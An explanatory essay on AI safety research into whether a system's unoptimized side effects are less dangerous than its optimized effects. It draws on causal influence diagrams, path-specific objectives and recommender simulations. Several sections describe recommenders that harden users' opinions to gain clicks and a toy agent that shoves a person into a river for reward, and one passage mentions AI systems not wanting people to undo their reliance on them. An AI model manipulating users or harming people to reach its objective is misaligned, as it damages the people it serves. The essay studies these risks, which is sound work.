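# Are the unoptimized side effects of AI systems less dangerous than optimized ones?

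## What makes an effect optimized or unoptimized?

An AI system changes many things besides the ones its designers built it to change. A route planner that shortens journeys also sends traffic down quiet streets, and a system that picks posts for a social media feed also changes what its readers believe. AI safety researchers call these changes side effects. One argument is that side effects are less dangerous than the effects a system is optimized to produce, because nothing steers them towards a weak point. They should therefore behave like random error, mostly cancelling out and seldom growing into a catastrophe. Whether this argument works depends first on which effects count as unoptimized, which is harder to settle than it looks.

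Catastrophe here means harm that is both very large and irreversible. A feed that wastes ten minutes a day for a hundred million people does a great deal of harm in total, but it isn't a catastrophe because those people can stop reading. A quarrel that permanently ends one friendship is irreversible but too small to count. If a feed hardened opinion in a country until civil war broke out, the result would meet both conditions. The definition sets no threshold in deaths or money, so some cases will be borderline. It also doesn't refer to aims, which leaves open whether a side effect can qualify.

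### Goal, means and by-product

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes an algorithm that recommends a series of posts to a user, with the objective of getting clicks. The designers want it to fit the posts to the user's interests, not to show polarising posts that manipulate the user into clicking more predictably. But the posts also change the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on.

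An effect can be a system's goal, a means to that goal, or a by-product. If an algorithm chooses posts to maximise clicks, clicks are the goal. A change in the user's opinions is a means if it brings in more clicks, and a by-product if it follows from the choice of posts but adds no clicks. An effect is optimized if some process selected it as a goal or a means. By-products are unoptimized effects, or side effects. A user's drift towards an extreme can be either optimized or unoptimized, and telling which requires looking at how the drift connects to the objective, because the user's behaviour can look the same in both cases.

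### Reading an incentive off a diagram

Causal influence diagrams make that connection explicit. They represent a decision problem as nodes joined by arrows, where an arrow means that one quantity directly affects another. A decision node (a rectangle) stands for what the system chooses, a utility node (a diamond) stands for what it maximises, and structure nodes stand for everything else. Arrows into a decision node show what information the system has when it chooses. The arrows never form a loop, and none leaves a utility node. A policy is a rule that turns the available information into a choice, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected utility.

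For the recommender, the decision is which posts to show and the utility is clicks. One arrow runs from the posts directly to the clicks, since some posts are more clickable than others. Another runs from the posts to the user's influenced opinions, and a third from those opinions to the clicks. A fourth runs from the user's original opinions to the influenced ones.

An instrumental control incentive on a variable X is a reason to influence X because doing so helps achieve the objective. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram with a single decision allows this incentive if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. Influenced opinions lie on such a path, but original opinions don't, because no arrow leads to them from the posts, even though the recommender could gain from changing them. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams.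 Part I* (2019) gives an everyday example, in which a person exercises to get fit and dirties some gym clothes. The dirty clothes are a side effect because they are downstream of the exercise but no arrow leads from them to fitness.

Without the path, no choice of numbers for the diagram can produce the incentive. With it, at least one choice does. An analyst can therefore use the diagram to rule an incentive out, but not to prove that one is present, and still less to say how strong it is. For that the formal definition is necessary. In a given context, the incentive exists if, for every optimal policy π*, some alternative decision d gives

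$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid pa_D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid pa_D]$$

Here U is utility and pa_D is the information available when the decision is made. U with the subscript X_d is the utility that results when the system acts as it normally would, but X takes the value it would have had under d. The comparison isolates the part of the decision's effect on utility that occurs through X.

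Some invented numbers illustrate this. Suppose neutral posts leave a user's opinions moderate, polarising posts harden them, and expected weekly clicks are as follows.

| | Opinions moderate | Opinions hardened |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral posts | 50 | 80 |
| Polarising posts | 60 | 90 |

The recommender can reach only two of these cells: neutral posts with moderate opinions (50 clicks) and polarising posts with hardened ones (90 clicks). Its optimal policy is therefore to show polarising posts. If the user saw those posts but held the opinions that neutral posts would have produced, clicks would fall from 90 to 60. The other 30 clicks depend on the hardened opinions, so hardening them is a means of getting clicks, and the recommender has an incentive to do it.

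None of this requires the recommender to have a concept of opinions. Carey's doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), distinguishes an incentive, which depends on how the world actually works, from intent, which depends on a model of what the agent believes. The graphical criterion is the same for both.

### What happens when designers cut the link

The recommender's instrumental control incentive on users' opinions depends on two causal arrows, one from posts to opinions and one from opinions to clicks. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that designers can do little about the first, because posts will influence people. But designers can remove the second by having the recommender maximise the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, instead of real clicks. The incentive then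 disappears, because posts can no longer affect the utility by influencing opinions.

The redesign leaves the arrow from posts to opinions in place. In the example above, the predicted clicks from a moderate user are 50 for neutral posts and 60 for polarising ones, so the optimal policy is still to polarise, and the user's opinions harden as before. The only change is that the hardening is now a side effect instead of a means to the objective. The redesign would have worked with slightly different numbers. If polarising posts got only 40 clicks from moderate users and 70 from hardened ones, the original recommender would still polarise (70 beats 50), but the redesigned one would switch to neutral posts (50 beats 40). Removing the incentive helps to the extent that the incentive drove the choice of posts.

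In practice, the predictor must also not learn the effects of opinion change from its training data, so Everitt and colleagues suggest training it to predict the clicks each post would get if a user saw only that post. Carey and colleagues warn that if another variable is correlated with opinions and still affects the objective, an incentive to influence that variable can lead to the same posts as an incentive to influence opinions would.

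In his thesis, Carey states that any redesign of this type requires the variable to be robust to unintentional influence. He says it is an open question when this condition holds. The safety argument similarly requires the parts of the world we care about to be stable when no process aims at them. Only experiments that remove an incentive can show what effects remain.

### The impact incentive

The instrumental control incentive excludes side effects by design, so checking for it would not reveal the risk from the redesigned recommender. Carey notes that a recommender may shift preferences unintentionally if the persuasive videos are also the ones the user would have clicked on before any shift. To cover such cases, a chapter he wrote with Langlois, van Merwijk, Legg and Everitt introduces the impact incentive. This broader concept includes variables that a system influences as a means to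 an end and those that change as a predictable side effect of optimal behaviour.

The definition compares two worlds. Choose a baseline policy π′, a measure of distance δ and a threshold c above zero. There is an incentive to impact X if every optimal policy π satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta(X^{\pi}, X^{\pi'})] > c$$

where the superscript marks the policy that produced that value of X. In words, no system can behave optimally without leaving X noticeably different from where the baseline would have left it. With neutral posts as the baseline, the redesigned recommender in the table meets this condition, because its only optimal policy hardens opinions.

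The graphical criterion is looser than the earlier one. A diagram allows an impact incentive on X if and only if X and some utility node are both downstream of the decision, though they need not lie on the same path. The utility node has to be downstream because otherwise the decision wouldn't affect utility, so every policy would be optimal, including the baseline, and nothing would push the system away from it. Even the electricity the servers use and the time users go to bed meet this criterion, so a diagram alone can't separate the impacts worth worrying about from the rest.

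*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) uses a similarly broad notion and gives the extreme example of an objective that rewards only randomness in the system's behaviour. The optimal policy is to act at random. This policy isn't chosen for its influence on anybody's preferences, but it may still push them away from the course they would naturally have taken. Under the narrower definition, this is an accidental side effect and no incentive exists. An unoptimized effect therefore need not be random, because a policy chosen without regard to an outcome can still change that outcome in a systematic way.

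Any talk of impact also needs a baseline, and the choice is not innocent. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) compares three for systems that pay a penalty for their side effects:

- The starting state. For the recommender, this would count every change of mind since launch, including those that users would have had anyway. In the paper's tests, penalties of this kind led agents to interfere with changes that were none of their doing.
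- Inaction, the world as it would be if the system had never acted. Here the tests produced offsetting: an agent earned its reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt, then broke the vase, because without the agent the vase would have broken.
- Stepwise inaction, which compares each action with doing nothing at that one step, given everything the system has done so far.

Carey also points out that adding a penalty for changed opinions to the objective restores the arrow from opinions to utility. This gives the recommender an instrumental control incentive to keep opinions near the baseline. This time, the designers have deliberately turned a side effect into an optimized effect.

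### Side effects are not errors

An error in the intended output is a failure at the goal itself, as when a recommender predicts a click and the user scrolls past, whereas a side effect can occur even when the output has no errors. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) assumes perfect filtering, so the recommender never suggests harmful content, though users may come across it on their own outside the platform. The recommender can still cause harm indirectly, because what it shows changes users' preferences, and with them the chance that users go on to harmful material elsewhere.

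We can learn little about a system's side effects from finding that its errors are random. A recommender, for example, could predict every click correctly while shifting all its users in the same direction. The safety argument can use statistics from the study of error only because errors and side effects both lack a target.

### Which process did the selecting?

So far, only the recommender has been optimizing, but in practice selection happens at several levels. A system may search for good actions while it runs. Training selects among possible systems, keeping the internal settings that scored well. Developers choose which versions to release, and market competition determines which products survive. An effect can be unoptimized at one level and optimized at another.

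Carey uses an example, which he credits to the researcher Paul Christiano, to show that the same effect can be a means or a side effect depending on what we treat as the agent. A Q-learner is a program that learns from experience how much reward to expect from each action in each situation, then takes the action with the highest expected reward. If the agent is the whole program and its utility is the reward, the next state of the world lies on the path from action to reward, so influencing that state is a means. If the agent is only the final step, which looks up the learned estimates and picks the largest, its utility is the estimate, which depends only on the present situation and the action. The effect on the next state is then a side effect, even though the physical process is the same. The learned estimates already include the value of the next state, so any harmful influence may still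 be finely tuned to the objective, as Carey concedes.

A feed trained on real clicks has the same structure. When it ranks posts, it may only look up scores, with no representation of anyone's opinions. But if posts that hardened opinions led to more clicks during training, those posts now have high scores. *Against Algorithmic Exploitation of Human Vulnerabilities* (Strümke, Slavkovik and Stachl, 2023) describes a troubling version of this, in which models trained on user data may pick up signs of depression, young age or gambling addiction and use them. Training may have selected this effect even though no developer intended it.

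People often call an effect a side effect because nobody intended it, even if optimization produced it. *Beyond Personalization* (2019), a paper on recommenders that serve several parties at once, cites an investigation that found no deliberate manipulation behind a bias. The bias was a "side-effect" of algorithms that optimized the click-through rate, the share of people shown an item who click on it. But if the biased results drew more clicks, the optimization selected them, so the bias was optimized in the sense used here. The argument from random error applies only to effects that are unoptimized in this stricter sense, because an effect that training rewarded has a direction even if nobody intended it.

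Selection by developers and markets can undo even a careful redesign. A company might build ten recommenders that all maximise predicted clicks, and so have no incentive to change opinions, then run them for a year and keep the one with the most real clicks. The ten would have accidentally shifted opinions in different ways, and the company would tend to keep one whose accidental shifts increased clicks. That choice would restore the link from opinions to clicks that the engineers removed. People outside the company can also optimise for changes in opinion. Carey mentions politically motivated content creators, who may lead users to extremism through a recommender that isn't designed to do this. They write posts to change minds, so the change of opinion is their goal even though it is a side effect of the algorithm that delivers the posts.

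## Why would unoptimized effects be safer, and how much does selection add?

An effect that no process selected can still do harm. The redesigned recommender, for example, continued to harden its users' opinions. The argument for worrying less about such effects has three premises.

1. Nothing searches for weak points. If hardened opinions bring clicks, a recommender will tend to find the posts that harden them most, including sequences that no person would think of. If they bring nothing, it will hit on those sequences only by coincidence.
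2. The errors have no common direction. Some posts push a reader one way and some the other, so most of the pushing cancels.
3. Nothing adapts when people correct the errors. If developers block one way of hardening opinions, a recommender that gains from hardening still has an incentive to find another. An accidental effect doesn't come back by a different route.

If all three hold, unoptimized effects rarely compound, and so they rarely become catastrophes.

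Each premise limits harm in a different way. Without a search, a single action is unlikely to do much damage. Cancellation keeps the effects of many actions from adding up. If 10,000 posts each shift a reader one unit left or right at random, the reader typically ends up about 100 units from the start (the square root of 10,000). If every post pushed the same way, the shift would be 10,000 units. And if nothing adapts, people can repair whatever damage remains. The conclusion can therefore still hold if one premise fails, because a drift that always runs the same way does little harm if it is slow and easy to reverse. But none of the premises implies the others. For example, a leaking pipe doesn't search for anything or adapt to repairs, but its drops all land in the same place, so the damage adds up.

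### Manipulable and stable

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) gives the clearest published form of the argument. It proposes a way to train a system to pursue its objective without using certain parts of the world as a means. To explain when this would improve safety, it defines three properties that a part of the world can have. A part is subtle if designers find it hard to specify a reward for it, manipulable if deliberate action can easily harm it, and stable if action that isn't aimed at it is unlikely to harm it.

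When a variable is subtle, designers can't simply reward the right outcome. There may be no ethical ranking of political beliefs, or nobody may trust the designers to write one. If a system can alter the mechanism that rewards it, even a perfect reward can't be enforced. The law may forbid the reward, as with rewarding a trading system for deliberately moving an asset's price. Or designers may want to divide roles, as when judges apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences. In all these cases, Farquhar and colleagues would rather remove the incentive to influence the variable than reward the right kind of influence.

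Removing the incentive deals with manipulability, but people are safe only if the variable is also stable. The paper compares a variable that is both manipulable and stable to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right spots but stays shut when someone fumbles with it at random or even uses it as a mallet. The paper suggests that political beliefs might be like this, because most people can think critically and are influenced from many directions.

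A second comparison comes from computer security, which distinguishes safety, the ability to withstand ordinary behaviour, from security, the ability to withstand malicious people. Some software makes users type "Delete my_repo" before it erases a repository (the stored code of a project). This adds safety because people are unlikely to type that by accident, but it adds no security because an intruder can type it as easily as the owner. A secret password would add both. Removing incentives is most useful for things that are safe but not secure, and the paper counts users' preferences among them.

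How well something withstands random damage depends on the thing itself, not on the aims of the AI system that damages it. In a discussion under *Why we mostly don't need to worry about AI*, a commenter points out that removing random weights from a large language model (some of the learned numbers that determine its output) doesn't do much to it. Changing one letter in a program's source code, however, will almost certainly stop the program from compiling. A particular power grid or friendship could be more like the model or more like the program.

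Farquhar and colleagues built a toy environment that illustrates the distinction. An agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path is too slow and earns a reward of 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push them into the river. A standard agent pushes the person and collects the 10. An agent with the paper's objective evaluates its actions as if the person stayed on the path, so it calculates no gain from pushing them and takes the long path.

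The researchers then gave this second agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step. It sometimes knocks the person into the river by accident, and then takes the short path this opens. If each push into the river subtracts 11 points, the standard agent scores −1 on average, the agent without the incentive scores 1, and the version that sometimes acts at random scores 0.9. Accidents lower the average score only slightly here because they are rare. But harming the person, unlike opening a puzzle box, takes only one shove, and a random shove does the same harm as a deliberate one. An unoptimized effect can be less dangerous because it is milder or because it happens less often, and low frequency is much weaker protection when a system acts millions of times.

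Stability is also hard to prove, because a single bad outcome from ordinary behaviour refutes it, however many good outcomes have been observed. If something can be manipulated, some course of action harms it, and a system might take that course for unrelated reasons. Proof of stability is therefore "contingent, empirical, and a matter of degree", as Farquhar and colleagues put it. They note that several earlier proposals for removing incentives rely on stability without acknowledging it. They think stability is a reasonable assumption for things that designers can isolate, such as the code that computes a reward, and for things that already withstand competing pressures, such as political preferences. It did not hold in their own simulated recommender, where users' preferences drifted even when the system chose topics at random.

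The reasoning about political preferences also has a gap. Rival campaigns put pressure on people's beliefs from opposing sides, and beliefs that stay stable under those conditions can still change under steady pressure from one side. This evidence therefore supports stability only if side effects have no common direction, which is one of the premises the argument needs to establish.

### Is anything searching?

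AI safety researchers disagree about whether anything searches for weak points, usually when arguing about whether AI safety resembles computer security. In the online discussion *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?*, one side holds that there is "no malicious ghost" trying to exploit weaknesses in alignment techniques. The other side replies that the adversarial selection comes from the system itself, or from the training process that produced it.

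Quintin Pope takes the first side in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. He argues that machine learning, like most fields, is unlike computer security. He considers raising children an important analogy for training, and parents don't do it with a security engineer's suspicion. A system in training doesn't face adversaries to the extent that a computer network does.

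For the effects at issue here, Pope's side is right by definition, because an effect is optimized if training or the system itself searches for ways to bring it about. The remaining dispute is over how many effects are optimized in this sense. If a feed hardens opinions, for example, calling that effect unoptimized assumes that training didn't reward it, which has to be shown.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had argued that people get useful things by understanding the parts and putting them together deliberately, while things put together at random either fail or have unintended side effects. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, an essay on an AI safety forum, responds that understanding the parts and assembling them deliberately is enough only when no optimizer much more powerful than the builder is at work. A badly made bridge falls down, but a badly made AI system could be more like a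 bridge that looks for its own weak points, hides them, and then brings down every other bridge as well.

The essay's example of adaptation is a prison in which inmates do maintenance work. The guards start watching office block 17 and punish anyone who digs there, so the inmates tunnel from block 18 instead. Watching one block has made the inmates more useful without making the prison more secure. The example also shows where the safety argument is right. If the problem in block 17 were damp, the guards could repair the wall without causing damp in block 18.

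Shah answered in the comments. He agreed that a system facing powerful adversarial optimizers needs security, but said the better plan is not to build such optimizers. Developers would still need to catch a system that was becoming one. No strong adversary would be working against the detector, but the danger is that "if there's a 'random' failure, that turns into adversarial optimization", which people then find hard to correct. In his view, developers need a very low failure rate when there is no adversary. He added that his comment assumes AI capabilities improve continuously.

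The safety argument needs a serious qualification, because an accident in training could leave a system with a goal that nobody selected. The accident is an unoptimized effect, since nothing aimed at it, but everything the system then does as a means to that goal is optimized. The argument's premises therefore hold for the accident but not for what follows. Cancellation doesn't help either, because the concern is whether the accident ever happens. If each training run has an independent 0.1% chance of such a failure, the chance of at least one in 1,000 runs is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

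### When only the average matters

In *Low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and so only about an AI system's average behaviour over periods much longer than retraining takes. This requires, among other things, that no AI system can quickly corrupt its own training or seize control of resources. Under these conditions, when a change in circumstances makes a system behave badly, its developers collect new data and retrain it before anything irreversible happens.

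He makes the condition precise. Let T be the number of decisions the system makes. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can cost, assuming good behaviour ever after, and let k be the delay, in decisions, before training can take account of any one of them. The goal is for the system's total shortfall, compared with one that always acts as people want, to stay within

$$O(\rho k \sqrt{T})$$

so that it grows no faster than a constant times ρk√T. Ignoring the constant, suppose a decision can cost at most 1 unit and the delay is 100 decisions. After a million decisions, the bound is 100,000 units, or 0.1 per decision. After 100 million decisions, it is a million units, or 0.01 per decision. The average loss shrinks the longer the system runs, because retraining catches up with its mistakes. The product ρk is the damage possible before retraining, and if that amounts to everything people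 value, the bound guarantees nothing.

Mathematicians can prove bounds of this type for convex problems, in which the loss is shaped like a bowl and training can't get stuck in a minimum that isn't the lowest. No such proof exists for neural networks. Christiano argues informally that they should behave similarly, and says he would change his mind if experiments showed otherwise.

Christiano's argument reaches a similar conclusion to the one about random error, but it doesn't rely on errors cancelling out. Even if a recommender pushed all its readers the same way, retraining would correct it, provided that the training loss registered the push. This condition is hard to meet for side effects. Christiano's utilities include everything people care about, whereas the loss of a recommender trained on clicks registers changes of opinion only through clicks. Such a recommender could go through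 a thousand rounds of retraining without correcting a drift that doesn't reduce clicks. Someone has to measure a side effect before training can correct it. Christiano leaves this problem open on purpose, since he introduced the low-stakes setting to isolate the task of finding a good objective.

He also argues that the overall stakes can be high even when the stakes of each decision are low. In a world full of safeguards, where any big change takes thousands of small steps, things could still deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" that people can't understand.

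In an interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano gave two reasons why people might be unable to undo their reliance on AI systems. The first is that the systems, by then doing nearly all the work, wouldn't want them to. This doesn't apply to pure side effects, and the premise about adaptation is most convincing here, because a drift in opinion doesn't act to preserve itself. The second is that nothing else may do the work as efficiently, which leaves people without a practical way to opt out. This applies fully to side effects. For example, a town can't easily close a polluting factory that is its only employer.

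### How far does an aimed push go?

A simple model puts a number on the value of searching for weak points. Suppose that a score, which could be a measure of harm or the output of an image classifier, is a weighted sum of d quantities. Write the weights as a list w. If a push v of length r changes the quantities, the score changes by

$$w \cdot v = \lVert w \rVert \, r \cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between the push and the weights. A push in the worst direction lines up with the weights, so cos θ is 1 and the score moves by ‖w‖r.

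For a push in a random direction, cos θ averages zero, and its typical size follows from symmetry. The squares of a unit vector's d components add up to 1. In a random direction no component is special, so each square averages 1/d. Since cos θ is the component along w, its typical size is 1/√d. An aimed push therefore moves the score about √d times as far as a random push of the same length, or about 100 times as far with 10,000 quantities.

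A 100 by 100 greyscale image has 10,000 pixel values. Suppose a classifier multiplies each value by a weight of either +1 or −1 and adds up the results, and its label flips if the sum changes by 50. If every pixel is altered by 0.01 and the signs of the changes are random, the changes nearly cancel, and the sum typically moves by about 1. If each sign instead matches the pixel's weight, the sum moves by 100 and the label flips. Both altered images differ from the original by the same amount per pixel, and a person would probably notice neither change.

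Researchers call inputs like the second one adversarial examples. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, says in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* that gradient descent is basically the only way to generate them. The attacker calculates which small change to the input would move the output most in the desired direction, makes that change and repeats. He refers to hundreds and thousands of papers on defences.

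Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Measuring attack vulnerability AI/ML models* reports that a team there improved on the state of the art by reaching 74% adversarial robustness on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes. If that measure has its usual meaning, the best classifier still mislabelled about a quarter of the pictures under attack. Each picture consists of 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), so the linear model would give an aimed push an advantage of about 55. This is only a rough guide because real classifiers aren't linear, though many are close to linear over a short enough distance.

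How much safer unoptimized effects are depends on d, the number of independent ways an effect can vary. If a system can shift a reader's opinions in only four such ways, √d is 2, and an accident does half as much as an attack. Nobody has measured d for political beliefs. The safety argument is strongest where harm requires thousands of small changes to line up, and it has little force where a few crude changes are enough.

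### Choosing among random draws

An attacker has to know the weights, or at least the local slope, to aim a push like this. A cruder kind of selection requires neither. Someone can try several options at random and keep the one with the highest score, as the company did when it built ten recommenders and kept the one with the most clicks. How much this adds depends on the number of options and on how often extreme values occur.

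The middle column of the table gives the expected largest value among n draws from a normal distribution (a bell curve). The right-hand column gives it for a heavy-tailed distribution, in which the chance of exceeding a large value x falls in proportion to 1/x³. Both columns are in standard deviations above the average.

| Number of draws | Normal distribution | Heavy-tailed distribution |
|---|---|---|
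| 100 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 13.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 155 |

With a normal distribution, the returns from selection diminish quickly. Going from 100 draws to a million less than doubles the best result. In the image example, a typical random change moved the sum by 1 and the aimed change moved it by 100. The best of a million random changes would move it by about 5, so one round of blind selection is much less effective than knowing the slope. Reaching even 10 by luck would take roughly 10²³ attempts.

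Selection has a larger effect when it is repeated. If a process keeps the best of 100 random changes, starts again from there, and does this 100 times, it moves the score by about 250. A hundred random changes without selection would typically move it by 10. Biological evolution selects in repeated rounds, and so does a market in which companies copy whichever product did best last year.

Selection also makes a common reassurance, a safety test on randomly chosen cases, understate the risk to people affected by a selected case. For example, a single draw from a standard normal distribution has about a 1 in 32,000 chance of exceeding 4, but the largest of a million draws is almost certain to exceed 4.

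In *Optimization Amplifies*, Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on AI safety, draws a general lesson from this by comparing two gambles. In the first, the world has a 1% chance of ending. In the second, it ends if some number greater than 2 is written with only 0s and 1s in every base from 2 to 6. He advises taking the second. Even without a proof, a rough argument that the coincidence is improbable justifies more than 99% confidence, because nothing arranges digits to produce it. Garrabrant would accept this ordinary scientific standard of confidence for averting an asteroid, a plague or global warming. He thinks it is inadequate for AI because "optimization amplifies things".

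On this view, side effects are like asteroids in that nothing aims them at causing harm, so researchers can estimate their danger by sampling, without having to prove that no bad case exists. The danger is easier to study but could still be large, since an asteroid could kill everyone without being aimed.

Heavy tails make both optimized and unoptimized effects worse. They arise, for example, when influences multiply instead of adding, as when each person who shares a post passes it on to several others. In the table, the best of a million heavy-tailed draws is 155 standard deviations above the average, so even blind selection becomes powerful. But a system that acts a million times without selection also produces a million draws, including the largest. Selection makes that extreme case more frequent, because a process that picks the largest of a million draws gets it every time, while one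 that doesn't pick gets it once in a million actions. If people can reverse the harm, this difference in frequency is most of what matters. If they can't, avoiding selection may only delay the harm.

### What if the accident is larger?

All these comparisons hold the size of the push fixed. This makes sense for adversarial examples, because attackers keep their changes small to avoid notice, but side effects have no such limit. In 10,000 dimensions, a random push 100 times as long as the aimed one typically moves the score just as far. A more capable system will often take larger actions, and its side effects can grow with them even if they remain random. Anyone relying on the √d advantage therefore needs to know both that the side effects are random and how large they are.

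Random and aimed failures are also more closely linked than the comparison suggests. Suppose we add random noise with a standard deviation of σ to each pixel of the same 10,000-pixel image. The noise has a total length of about 100σ. Suppose also that the classifier mislabels 1% of the noisy copies and that the boundary between the two labels is flat. Since 1% of a normal distribution lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above the average, the boundary must be 2.33σ from the original image. An attacker can therefore reach it with a change about 1/43 as long as the noise.

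If engineers made the classifier 10,000 times more reliable, so that it mislabeled only one noisy copy in a million, the boundary would move out to 4.75σ. That would only about double the length of the push an attacker needs. Changing the boundary's shape would not help much either. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that, for a given error rate under noise, a flat-edged region of errors is as far from a typical noisy copy as any region can be.

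A rare accidental failure is a sign of weak points nearby, and a very low accident rate is poor evidence that there are none. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment in which a neural network had to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3. The network learned to be right almost all the time, but its boundary still left some points of one sphere on the wrong side. In a space of many dimensions, getting the whole boundary right is much harder than rarely making a mistake. So a system can be safe without being secure, as the argument that side effects are less dangerous requires. For the same reason, a record of harmless accidents can't show that deliberate action would be harmless too.

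The √d figure also assumes that the direction of a random push is independent of the direction that does the most harm, and even a very slight connection changes the result. In 10,000 dimensions, a push at 84 degrees to the most harmful direction is almost perpendicular to it, but the cosine of that angle is about 0.1, so the push moves the score about ten times as far as a typical random push. A recommender could lean this slightly towards harmful posts without any incentive to do so, and if the lean persists from one post to the next, its effects add up.

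## Does a side effect stop pointing one way once nothing rewards it?

A side effect can keep pointing one way after nothing rewards it, because its direction can also come from other sources. For example, a recommender may favor posts that harden opinions because hardened users click more, which leads training to strengthen that tendency. If this reward were the only source of direction, the recommender's effects on opinions would mostly cancel out once it was removed. Researchers have developed a way to remove the reward and tested it in a simulation, where the tendency weakened but didn't disappear.

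### Scoring an action as if the person had not changed

Farquhar and colleagues call their method a path-specific objective. It protects delicate state, their term for any part of the world that is both subtle and manipulable, such as a user's political beliefs. The designers decide which variables are delicate, and the agent then chooses each action in four steps.

1. It takes some default action for comparison, such as the one a simple, trusted policy would choose.
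2. It predicts how the delicate variables would develop after the default action.
3. For each action it could really take, it predicts the effect on everything else, while keeping the delicate variables at the values from step 2.
4. It picks the action with the highest predicted reward.

In symbols, the score of an action a is

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\, Z_{\bar a},\, a}$$

where π is the policy the agent expects to follow afterwards, ā is the default action, and Z with the subscript ā stands for the values that the delicate variables would take after it. An ordinary agent would use the values that a itself produces. Swapping them cuts every path that runs from the action through the delicate variables to the reward, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on them. The values from step 2 must not depend on the action under evaluation, even indirectly, or the incentive returns.

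Designers can estimate those values by simulating a default policy, applying a rule for how the variables usually change, or freezing them at their current level. When effects spread over several time steps, experiments alone generally can't supply the numbers, so designers also need a simulator or extra assumptions. This is because the calculation mixes two histories, one in which the delicate variables respond to the default action and one in which everything else responds to the real action.

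In the ice cream example, the calculation compares the long path, which earns 1, with the short path, which earns 10 once the person blocking it is in the river.

| Plan | Actual reward | Reward with the person held on the path | Actual reward minus 11 for a push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long path | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Push, then short path | 10 | 0 | −1 |

An ordinary agent compares 10 with 1, while an agent with the path-specific objective compares 0 with 1. A penalty of 11 would also prevent the push, but the method is meant for cases where nobody knows what penalty to set.

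The agent also has no reason to keep the person on the path. If the person is already in the river, the agent counts the full 10 for the short path and takes it, so the version that sometimes acts at random averages 1.43 in actual reward and 0.9 after the penalty. The difference of 0.53 is about a twentieth of 11, so the agent pushes the person into the river in roughly one run in 20. Farquhar and colleagues consider it desirable that the agent can then switch to the short path, since avoiding that path wouldn't undo the push. An agent that had the same accidents but always took the long path would average only about 0.5 after the penalty.

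However, the clumsy agent earns more actual reward than the careful one, 1.43 versus 1. A company that selected agents based only on actual reward could therefore bring the incentive back, as it did when it kept the recommender with the most clicks.

### Cats and pandas

An example from an online discussion of this kind of redesign shows what removing the incentive does achieve. A recommender offers a user five posts in a row, each as a link at the bottom of the one before, and the user leaves on failing to click. The user clicks a link about cats with a probability of 50%. A first link about pandas does worse, at 40%, but anyone who reads about pandas becomes so fond of them that they click every panda link after that. The expected numbers of clicks are

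$$\text{cats: } 0.5 + 0.5^2 + 0.5^3 + 0.5^4 + 0.5^5 \approx 0.97$$

$$\text{pandas: } 0.4 \times 5 = 2.0$$

A recommender that maximises clicks will show the pandas. One that scores posts as if opinions never changed will give every panda link a 40% chance of being clicked. That works out to only 0.66 expected clicks, so it will show the cats instead. It loses about half the possible clicks, and the user's opinion of pandas stays the same.

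In the panda strategy, the recommender accepts a lower chance of a click now in order to change the user and get more clicks later. Without an incentive to change the user, it has no reason to give up clicks now. *MONA* (2025) uses the same graphical criterion to analyse a training method for tasks with many steps. The agent optimizes its immediate reward and an approval score for each action, and ignores later rewards. It therefore has an incentive to control the state its action leads to directly, but not the states after that, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has an incentive to control all of them. An agent trained with MONA has no reason to pursue elaborate schemes, though its actions can still affect later states.

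The redesign doesn't remove influence that doesn't require giving up immediate clicks for later ones. If the first panda link were also more likely to be clicked, the recommender would still show it, just as it kept showing polarising posts when moderate users clicked on them more. And if every available post changed opinions in some way, no method of choosing among them could prevent that.

### Drift in a simulated recommender

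Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in a simulation that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike had built, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each of 2,000 steps, the simulation draws some users, with more loyal types more likely to be drawn, and a small neural network picks a type of article for each. The probability of a click equals the user's current interest in that type of article. A click makes the user more loyal, and seeing an article makes the user slightly more interested in its type, whether or not they click.

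These networks compete in a population where, every 10 steps, copies of the best performers replace the worst, which creates the incentive to change users. A network whose users have developed predictable tastes gets more clicks, so the simulation is more likely to copy it. The researchers therefore changed the score used to choose which networks to copy, calculating it as if users' preferences had stayed at their starting values or had developed under a default.

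Across 100 runs with different random seeds, this slowed the drift in preferences but didn't stop it. All three ways of estimating the default worked about equally well, though simulating a default policy did slightly better. The networks lost little accuracy, and training took less than 15% longer. Loyalty kept changing as before, as the researchers wanted, because they saw nothing wrong with winning loyalty through good service.

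Preferences drifted even when the system chose articles at random, but they drifted faster under a trained network. Suppose a user sees one article at each of the 2,000 steps. A random recommender will show each of the 10 topics about 200 times, give or take 13, so the pushes towards different topics nearly balance. A recommender that has correctly identified the user's favourite topic may show it almost every time, and then nearly all the pushes go towards that topic. They go the same way because the recommender is accurate, as its designers wanted.

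Results from an older remedy support this explanation. The remedy moves the networks between groups of users at every step, so a network seldom benefits from the users it has changed. In the simulation, this slowed learning at first, and there was less drift. Later it made the networks more accurate, and drift increased.

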